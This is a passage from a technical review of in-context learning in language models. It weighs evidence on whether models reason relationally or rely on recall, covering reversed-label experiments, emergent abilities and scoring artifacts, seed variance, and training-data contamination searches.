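| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | 0–5 points lower |
| Inputs replaced by unrelated sentences | 3–16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Labels replaced by random English words | 5–16 points lower when models predicted labels from inputs, but 0–2 points when they predicted inputs from labels |
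| Inputs or labels left out | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

The models seemed to need examples of the kind of text, the possible labels and the layout, but hardly needed to see which label belonged to which text. Min and colleagues concluded that training on ordinary text had already taught the models the connection, for instance between a good review and the word "positive". They write that the models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the pairing in the examples, but do learn in a looser sense, because the examples make their answers more accurate.

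Making every label wrong often did little harm. With all labels wrong, MetaICL, a small model fine-tuned for in-context learning, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. In the two-rule example above, 16 reversed labels would multiply the odds of the reversed rule by about 2 × 10¹⁵. Models that barely react to so much evidence are probably not using the pairings of inputs and labels, which is task recognition in Pan and colleagues' strict sense.

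Some results are exceptions to the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points with random labels on a set of financial news sentences, and nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

The random-label result also applies only to tasks that a solver can do from the input alone. Anyone who reads English can tell whether a review is favourable without seeing other reviews. But "fork window ?" has no right answer without the lines before it, and a model that ignored how those lines were arranged could only guess between "fork" and "window". The same is true of Musker and colleagues' table of clothes and symbols. So a model can't solve these problems just by recognising the inputs and the possible answers.

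### Reversed and meaningless labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Google researchers, 2023) found that the pairing of inputs with labels does affect larger models. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the labels in each prompt's demonstrations (16 per label) but scored answers by the original labels. A model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual score, while one that followed it perfectly would fall far below the 50% expected from guessing.

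Reversing the labels in the prompt's examples barely changed small models' answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with the usual labels to 22.5% with all of them reversed, so it followed the reversed labels on more than three quarters of the test items. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell to about chance but not below, which means they stopped following the usual labels but did not switch to the reversed ones.

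In another experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Accuracy fell sharply in small models but only slightly in large ones. Google's PaLM models give the cleanest comparison because they were trained on the same data and differed only in size. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored near chance with the new labels, while the one with 540 billion did much better.

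Pan and colleagues tested models from three families on 16 datasets, using demonstrations with correct, random or abstract labels. The abstract labels were numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned at random for every prompt so that a model could not benefit from associations such as one between "0" and bad reviews. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for models with 350 million weights and stayed nearly flat as models grew. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model was as accurate with abstract labels as with correct ones.

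The same GPT-3 model could not follow reversed labels in the Google experiments. Learning what a neutral symbol stands for is apparently easier than acting against an established association, as the Bayesian account would predict. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models, which can partly overcome the old association, still usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with the original ones.

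A model's success at following reversed labels is evidence against pure recall for the same reason that its success on a counterfactual variant is. If the model relied on the usual link between words such as "wonderful" and the label "positive", it would still label a favorable review "positive". To output "negative", it has to use the pairing in the prompt. Having memorized the review would not help either, since its original label would also be "positive".

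The model nevertheless learns little from the prompt. It still uses its stored knowledge of which reviews are favourable, and learns from the demonstrations only which of two labels to attach. Two labels can be assigned in only two ways, so a stored rule of giving the opposite answer would be enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to reversed labels is consistent with Bayesian updating, and the two-rule example above shows how. The experiments therefore rule out recognition that ignores the pairing of reviews with labels, but not selection between stored rules.

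Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks phrased as instructions, helped PaLM models learn meaningless labels, with a gain of 9.6 percentage points for the smallest. But the instruction-tuned models never fell below chance with reversed labels, whereas ordinary PaLM fell to 31%. The Google researchers infer that the tuning strengthened existing associations more than it strengthened learning from the prompt. It doesn't always prevent a model from following reversed labels, though, since text-davinci-002 followed them despite also having been fine-tuned to respond to instructions.

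### Copying the answers instead of doing the task

Demonstrations can also mislead a model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems whose answers happened to form a series. For example, the answers to 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189 are 1, 2 and 3. If the next problem is 68 − 60, a model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the accidental pattern in the prompt answers 4. Wen and colleagues associate copying such patterns with induction and successor attention heads, and doing the task with function vector heads.

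On this test, the accuracy of the open model OLMo3-32B changed sharply between versions saved at different points in its training. It was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while scores on ordinary tests hardly moved. When the labels in the prompt were reversed, the model similarly switched, from one saved version to another, between following those labels and following the associations it had learned in training. On film reviews, small models consistently kept to the labels learned in training, while large ones often followed the examples in the prompt.

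These swings suggest that one network can contain both ways of answering, and that small changes in training can affect which one prevails. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that models with more competition did worse at in-context learning. Testing one finished model could therefore mislead researchers about what models of its size can do.

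### Do emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues (2024) challenged claims of emergent reasoning, arguing that in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language together account for the abilities described as emergent. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effects of demonstrations, instruction tuning and prompts that ask for written-out reasoning.

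Instruction tuning should be considered separately because it gives a model practice at many tasks. If a tuned model solves a problem without demonstrations, that practice may explain its success, so the result is weak evidence of an ability that emerged without direct training. Lu and colleagues found that, without demonstrations, the models they tested did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language. They concluded that instruction tuning improves performance in general but does not produce genuine reasoning.

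Their results fit the view that models need demonstrations to perform these tasks. This is evidence against relational reasoning only if in-context learning and relational reasoning are distinct, and they may sometimes overlap. Solving an ABA puzzle involves both in-context learning, because the rule is available only in the prompt, and relational reasoning, because the answer depends on how the items relate. Calling the ability "just" in-context learning does not explain how the model gets from the demonstrations to the answer.

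If a model fails a task without demonstrations but succeeds with them, the demonstrations did not necessarily teach it the task. In Min and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations with random labels helped almost as much as demonstrations with correct labels, which suggests that the models mostly lacked information about the format. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a bare question with another question. Demonstrations make it easier to work out what kind of answer the tester wants, which is an auxiliary demand in Hu and Frank's terms.

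Berti and colleagues also consider Lu and colleagues' findings dated because later models improved so much. But the success of reasoning models does not refute the claim, which is about abilities that emerge without direct training.

### Learning material that training did not supply

Film reviews are a poor test of learning because models have been trained on so many of them. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CL-bench, from material that was unlikely to be in models' training data. Experts prepared 500 documents or sets of documents and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country, adapted some from existing sources, and took some from very new or obscure ones. A model might have to decide a court case under the invented laws, or write instructions for a drone using an unfamiliar manual.

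When the researchers withheld the documents, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the documents, ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These are reasoning models from 2025, so the scores do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do. The jump from under 1% is good evidence that the models used new information from the prompt, but weaker evidence that they learned new ways of reasoning. Someone who knows how to apply a law to a case can apply an invented law without learning a new way to reason. Dou and colleagues stress that the knowledge is new but the reasoning ability comes from the model.

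Tasks in which a model has to find a law in data come closer to rule induction. They share a category with tasks about simulated environments, and the models averaged only 11.8% on that category. Dou and colleagues conclude that induction is harder for models than applying stated rules, but their detailed results are less uniform. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall average, but only 16.8% of those based on observations. Some of the low category average comes from the simulation tasks, which do not always require finding a law.

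The scoring is also strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer has to meet all of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, met 76% of the requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed only one requirement. About three quarters of these were local rules about the answer, such as including a prescribed warning message. In these cases the model often had the right facts but had overlooked an instruction elsewhere in a long document.

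Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 list the document's rules for a valid answer, write a draft, check it against the list and repair it, which raised its score to 28.14%. This modest gain required no new training or information, so the original score understated what the model could learn from the document. However, the 281 near misses make up only about a fifth of the failures, and most tasks remained unsolved.

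An artificial language allows more control than documents do. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, generated strings from grammars and compared models that saw examples in the prompt with models fine-tuned on the same examples. In one grammar, some of the building blocks were:

| Block | Possible forms |
|---|---|
| P | 3 1, or 1 2 3 |
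| Q | 6 5, or 6 4 5 |
| R | 9 8 7, or 8 7 |

One kind of larger block is Q R P or R P Q, so 6 5 8 7 3 1 is valid. Changing the last digit to 2 makes it invalid, because P cannot be 3 2. Further rules combine these larger blocks into long strings.

The researchers tested whether 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one small error. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

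Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. Scores for in-context learning with up to 32 examples varied much more, from an average of 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families to 0.59 for Llama-3. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually did better, though in-context learning came close in a few models. The models therefore learned something about a grammar they could not have memorised, but many learned little.

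The two methods did equally well on altered versions of the grammar, and both succeeded only on the version closest to the original. This is a weak test of abstraction, because the examples contained no hint of the altered rules.

Changing the tokens is more informative, because the grammar stays the same. In-context learning performance depended on whether the strings used digits, letters or other tokens, and was worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in training. A rule that applies to any token should work equally well with all of them. But a model may also have trouble telling rare tokens apart, and so could fail before it applies any rule. Fine-tuning can correct that problem by changing how the model represents the tokens, which a prompt cannot do.

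### Learning a rule or finding one

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, despite the objection that a model using demonstrations does not explicitly store what it observes and relies on prior knowledge. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, the argument uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learner succeeds if enough examples make it likely to be nearly right on new ones. De Wynter tested four models on nine kinds of formal-language task, with up to 100 demonstrations, and accuracy rose steadily as the number of demonstrations increased.

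By that standard, selecting a stored rule can also count as learning, because the definition concerns how well the learner does on new items and doesn't specify where the rule came from. In the two-rule example, four demonstrations reduce the chance of a wrong label under the reversed rule from 89% to 11%, even though the learner already had both rules.

Changing the prompt cannot settle where a model's rule came from either, because the model could have acquired that rule, or one very like it, in training. Pan and colleagues concede that their own evidence leaves this possibility open, since a model might succeed with abstract labels by mapping them back to familiar concepts, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models failed to learn mappings outside the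 family of tasks they were trained on, but nobody knows exactly where that family ends for a large language model.

Experiments can still make selection a less plausible explanation by requiring the model to get more information from the prompt. There are two ways to assign two labels, but 720 ways to assign six, and far more possible grammars. A model is unlikely to have stored every assignment or grammar separately. It could have stored parts that it combines according to the prompt, but then the difference between finding a rule and learning one is hard to define. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) accordingly treats task selection and generalisation within a single theory.

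Task recognition also differs from recall of an answer. Suppose training has given a model the general rule "repeat the first item, whatever it is", and two ABA lines lead it to apply that rule to words it has never seen together. The task is familiar, but the answer still depends on a relation between the items. Conversely, a model that learns to write "foo" for good reviews has learned a new mapping, but it may not have worked out any relation beyond which label goes with which kind of review.

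## Performance across model sizes and training runs

Larger models were better at following reversed labels and at learning what a meaningless label stood for. Results like these are the main evidence for the claim that relational reasoning emerges with scale. But a larger model can also store more of its training text, and better recall raises scores too.

### Abilities that seemed to arrive at a certain size

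In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tests on which small models did no better than guessing but larger ones did. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion, so the threshold depended on more than the difficulty of the task.

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, are better evidence that scale helps. GPT-3 failed the test even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that reading only from left to right made the model poorly suited to it. PaLM also reads only from left to right, yet its accuracy rose above chance when Google increased its size from 62 to 540 billion weights.

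Few of the tests had much to do with relations. Of the eight that Wei and colleagues plotted, the closest to analogy asks a model to map concepts such as compass directions onto a small world written out as text. Only the largest GPT-3 model beat guessing on it. They also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection to which many researchers contributed. On 67 of these, accuracy stayed near chance and then rose well above it. These are the results for some tasks that involve comparing items or inferring a rule:

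| BIG-Bench task | Result as models grew |
|---|---|
| Analogical similarity | Near chance until PaLM |
| Odd one out | Near chance until PaLM |
| List functions (inferring a rule from examples of changed lists) | Improved smoothly |
| Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus | No model did better than guessing |

"Analogical reasoning" was among the five labels with the highest share of tasks on which performance improved suddenly. This is weak evidence, because the tasks' contributors chose the labels and a label needed only five tasks to be included. Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend in which kinds of tasks were emergent.

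PaLM's success on tasks where earlier models scored near chance isn't necessarily due to size, since the smallest PaLM model has 8 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better training data might explain this, or the way PaLM splits numbers into single digits.

### Does the jump come from the scoring?

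In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two measures give very different impressions of the same models:

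| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Between 0.6 and 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers rises sevenfold. A model in the top row would probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it would appear unable to do the task. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

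"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Choosing a strict enough measure also made an "emergent" ability appear in image-processing networks.

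On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice score of 1 or 0. These are also among the most common ways to score a test, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The objection shows that a jump in accuracy need not reflect a sudden change in the model. It doesn't show what the smaller models were getting better at, which matters for analogies. In a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?, a model that only copies i, j and k gets three of the four letters right. If larger models then learned the successor relation all at once, their score per letter would rise from about 75% to 100%, which looks like a modest gain even though the one letter that tests the relation would have gone from mostly wrong to right. For an ABA line, where the answer can be a single token, the length of the answer cannot create a jump.

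Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a smooth measure can mislead. A model's loss is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. On three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's loss fell with size while its accuracy stayed at chance. But the wrong answers also became more probable, because larger models made fewer extreme predictions. The right answers became more probable than the wrong ones only past a certain size. Until then, the models had become less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

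Berti and colleagues note that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and transcription into the phonetic alphabet, still jumps when the measure changes. They also think one of Schaeffer and colleagues' definitions of emergence was too strict. It divides the total gain in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, and the result must exceed 100 to count as emergence. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give (90 − 5) ÷ 10 = 8.5, so a leap from 20% to 90% would not count. This criticism of the definition doesn't affect the arithmetic experiment, which provides the strongest evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues' objection.

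### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss, the average penalty for a model's predictions on the training text. This loss falls as a model gets larger or trains longer. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets as training went on. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

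On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. With the amount of training text fixed, loss depends on the number of weights N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, it needs a model with

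N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A threshold in loss therefore looks like a threshold in size. Training on more text lowers the loss of a model of any given size, so a smaller model can cross the same threshold. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on one of these exams after training on more and better-filtered text.

They also tested whether the scoring method had created the threshold. For the exams, they measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores improved but got no better than 0.75, so the models were only moving from bad guesses towards giving every option the same probability. The same could be true of LaMDA's smooth Brier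 curves, which Schaeffer and colleagues offered as evidence against emergence.

This is a good answer to the metric objection for the exams. Du and colleagues did not report the same check for the mathematics problems, where exact-match scoring could still exaggerate the jump. On the exams, a model also has to learn the multiple-choice format before its knowledge can show. But format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

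*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied small transformers that had to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Larger models learned to do this from fewer examples, but models of nearly all sizes gained the ability at about the same loss. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence.

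The result from Du and colleagues casts some doubt on the claim that relational reasoning needs a large model, because it implies that size is one of several ways to reach a low loss. However, none of the 12 datasets they used tests analogy. Loss also doesn't show whether a model has memorised text or learned its rules, since both reduce it.

### Same size, different outcome

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training text. Training a large model many times would cost too much, so most published curves show only one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times to see how much the results depend on the seed.

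Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the digits in reverse order and received hints about position, which makes the task learnable. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successes rose gradually with size. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

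Suppose that successful models score 100% and failed ones 0%. These invented figures show how the same results can look either smooth or sudden:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

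Four in ten models of the second size learned the task and the rest did not, so the 40% average does not describe any individual model. The single runs make the ability seem to appear only at the third size, because the one run at the second size was among those that failed. With other seeds, the last column could have been 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%.

Models also needed a minimum size to add numbers longer than those in training. One-layer models never succeeded, however wide they were, even though they added numbers of the training lengths perfectly. Successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Most models of that size still failed, so with only one run per size, the estimated threshold would have been too high.

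Zhao and colleagues could not retrain a large language model from scratch 80 times, so they reset the last parts of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, to random weights and continued training. The training text was mostly news, mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam on many subjects. The version with 0.5 billion weights nearly always failed when exam questions made up 5% of the text. At 10%, some runs learned to answer in the right format and others did not. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored at least about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion weights reached that level consistently when exam questions made up only 10% of the text. Increasing the share of exam questions had much the same effect as using a larger model, at least for learning the format.

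Their third experiment bears most directly on the choice between a relational rule and a shortcut. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "the dog will sleep" into "will the dog sleep?". Two rules fit such examples. One moves the main auxiliary verb, which requires the structure of the sentence, and the other moves the first auxiliary verb in the line. They come apart on a sentence such as "the dog that can bark will sleep":

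- Moving the main auxiliary gives "will the dog that can bark sleep?"
- Moving the first auxiliary gives "can the dog that bark will sleep?"

The question examples in training fit both the structural rule and the first-auxiliary rule, but other sentences in the training text could favour one or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the structural rule, three-layer models typically got about 70% of the test questions right, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models got 100%, but some got 0% because they had learned to apply the first-auxiliary rule every time.

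Making these models larger made them more systematic, but the random seed still affected which strategy they learned. If larger language models behave similarly, some could rely entirely on a shortcut even when the average score across models on a relational test is high.

### What changes when an ability appears

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models just before and just after they gained an ability. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved versions, or checkpoints, from each training run.

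In one task, the prompt gave a sequence and then repeated it up to the last item, which the model had to supply. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this. Among smaller models, some learned it and others of the same size never did. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

In a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Since probability is continuous, the scoring can't have caused the jump. Around the same time, several attention heads became sparse, meaning they focused on a few positions instead of spreading their attention almost evenly. One head came to focus on the previous token and another on the item to copy.

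To test whether these attention patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues recorded them in up to 16 heads at the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one, without changing its weights. The earlier model then gave the right answer a much higher probability, recovering most of the gain. The method also worked for completing a pattern and for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Apparently, the earlier models mainly needed to learn where to attend.

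Experiments on artificial data suggest why size helps. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and a model had to discover which three. The total loss fell in steps as the model learned the right positions for one output bit after another. Biasing the model's attention towards the right positions from the start let it learn the task almost immediately. Adding attention heads made learning more efficient, but enlarging each head soon stopped helping.

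A language model's training loss averages over a great many such patterns, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns each pattern abruptly. In the same way, an average over seeds can rise smoothly when each run either succeeds or fails. The average loss also doesn't show how much models with different seeds disagree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that early in training, between about steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions of Pythia models with different seeds grew less similar, though each model's loss kept falling. The predictions of larger models later became more similar again, while those of the smallest hardly did. The disagreement was greatest on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

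Copying the next item of a repeated sequence is a very simple use of relations, and it is not enough to complete an ABA line. The Pythia results therefore explain how one part of in-context learning can appear suddenly and why larger models acquire it more reliably, but not how a model learns to follow a more abstract rule.

### Abilities that come and go

Baherwani and colleagues found that once a model had learned one of their tasks, it kept the ability. Wen and colleagues instead found that performance swung back and forth during training on tests where a tempting pattern competes with the right answer, such as subtraction problems whose earlier answers run 1, 2, 3. They call these swings "mode-hopping" and observed them in OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion.

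One test uses a well-known trick question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The smaller OLMo3 model gave the tempting answer through nearly all of its training, while the larger one switched back and forth.

Another test gives a model about 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then asks questions that require identifying the person, such as who their doctor was. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B named the person correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions still swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Identifying the person did not guarantee that the model would use the identity to answer.

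Wen and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. The swings remained when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, so strict scoring was not the cause. One more training step barely changed the probabilities. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Their explanation is that general and shallow methods compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training text helps determine which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo3-32B on text chosen to encourage either the arithmetic or the continuation of the series. Each kind of text stabilised the model's behaviour in the intended direction. This supports the claim about training text, though only for one test, and it doesn't establish that limited space is the cause.

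The two studies are compatible. The Pythia models improved by learning to copy, but in Wen and colleagues' tests, copying or continuing the pattern is a likely error that a model has to avoid. A model can therefore keep the ability to copy while its use of other methods appears and disappears.

"Mode" is also too general a term for these results. Across checkpoints, a model's success with reversed labels on one set of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 with its success on another. The correlations between datasets were higher in larger models but usually still low. So a model can follow the examples on one dataset but rely on associations learned in training on a very similar one.

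### Why a rising curve fits both explanations

Larger models are usually trained on more text too. The largest LaMDA model was trained on 674 billion tokens, while one with 2.1 billion parameters was trained on 137 billion. A model learns more about how things relate from more text, but that text also contains more worked puzzles and is more likely to overlap with the test.

Comparing a small untuned model with a large tuned one can't isolate the effect of size, because fine-tuning also affects performance. Wei and colleagues describe an instruction-tuning method that harmed models with 8 billion weights or fewer and helped those with about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got similar benefits in a model with 11 billion weights and a different design. Separating the effects of tuning and size is particularly important in zero-shot tests, because Lu and colleagues argue that instruction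 tuning explains much of what looked like emergent reasoning.

Some comparisons hold one or more of these factors fixed:

| Comparison | The same for each model | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 125 million to 175 billion weights | Amount of text (300 billion tokens) | Size and computation |
| PaLM, 8 to 540 billion weights | Amount of text (780 billion tokens) | Size and computation |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion weights) and Gopher (280 billion) | Computation, roughly | Size and amount of text |
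| Du and colleagues' models at equal loss | Source of text, basic design and loss | Size and amount of text |
| OLMo3, 7 and 32 billion weights, at equal computation | Computation | Size and amount of text so far |

After training on the same amount of text, the larger OLMo3 model resisted tempting patterns more often than the smaller one. But it needed between four and five times as much computation to process that text, since computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. When Wen and colleagues compared the models at equal computation, the larger one had no advantage. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from training that was longer or used more computation.

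Larger models have more weights and can store more text, so no comparison between sizes can hold the capacity to memorise constant. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that larger models memorise more of their training data. They also describe a test of common false beliefs on which larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat the falsehoods, probably because they had memorised more.

Larger models should score better whether they rely on relational reasoning or recall. More attention heads give a model more chances to learn the right patterns for reasoning, and a larger model can also store more problems and templates. Altered problems can help separate the two explanations. If scale mainly improves recall, larger models should gain most on the original problems, and the gap between original and altered scores should widen. If scale mainly improves the handling of relations, scores on altered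 problems should rise as well, and the gap should eventually narrow.

The best evidence of this kind comes from tests with reversed and meaningless labels, which the larger PaLM models handled better than the smaller ones. But assigning one of a few labels is very different from mapping a system of relations.

There is little evidence on analogies themselves. In tests by Musker and colleagues and by Stevenson and colleagues, larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but the models also differed in training.

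Any size trend on the digit matrices may come partly from the answer format, since Hu and Frank found that having to write the answer generally hurt smaller models' performance more than larger models'. Training can also greatly change performance among models of the same size, as it did for Webb and colleagues' GPT-3 variants.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models of several sizes, trained on the same text with several seeds per size, on both original and altered analogy problems. That comparison would distinguish relational reasoning from recall of training patterns as explanations for how models solve analogies.

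## Comparing answers with the training data

Researchers can look for recall more directly by examining the training text. If that text contains a problem with its solution, or thousands of solved problems of the same kind, the model's correct answer is weak evidence of relational reasoning.

### Seen items and seen tasks

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two kinds of overlap between a test and the training data. In item contamination, the training text includes the test's own questions and answers. In task contamination, it includes other solved examples of the same task. A model trained on enough solved letter-string puzzles could complete a new one from a template, and the test would not be zero-shot even if the prompt contained no demonstrations.

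Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination in 12 models and 16 classification datasets. Their baseline was the score from always giving the most common label. Models beat this baseline much more often on datasets released before developers collected the models' training text than on later ones. In 51 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training text and the model could not write an example of the task on request. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of those pairs.

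This result is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the 51 pairs involve weak models and only seven include one of the three newest GPT-3 models. Few of the datasets were newer than those three models' training text, and the models could write examples of some of the newer ones.

A model's ability to write examples of a task is a sign that it saw such examples in training. The model text-davinci-003, which did better than students on Webb and colleagues' matrices, could write examples for 13 of the 16 datasets. But a capable model might also invent an example of a task it had only read about, and none of the 16 was an analogy task.

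Li and Flanigan also searched by hand through the small fine-tuning sets of two models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's set contained 33 examples of a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on that test than LLaMA, the model it was built from. However, Vicuna also gained 10.3 points on StrategyQA, a question-answering test for which they found no examples, so some of the improvement must have another cause.

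### Searching the text

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine for training text, avoids this by sorting the text in advance. It lists every position in the text alphabetically, according to the words that follow from there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the list would be:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
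4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

To look up "the dog ran", the program finds where the phrase would go in the list, which is just after "the dog". The entry that shares the longest opening with the phrase is always next to that place, so the longest match here is "the dog". Each step rules out half of the remaining entries, so about 40 comparisons are enough for trillions of tokens.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to compare a model's answers with its entire training text, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the open model OLMo-2-32B. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in that text. It then keeps the stretches least likely to match by chance, because they are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

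In one case, OLMo solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The tool found one line of OLMo's solution in the training data, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMo may have memorized that line, but the match doesn't explain how it came to use this calculation for the problem. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer.

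The location of matches can also mislead. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same method to OLMo's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decision. The low share in the decision does not rule out copying, because a decision usually takes far fewer words than the reasoning before it and so would contain few matching tokens even if it were copied.

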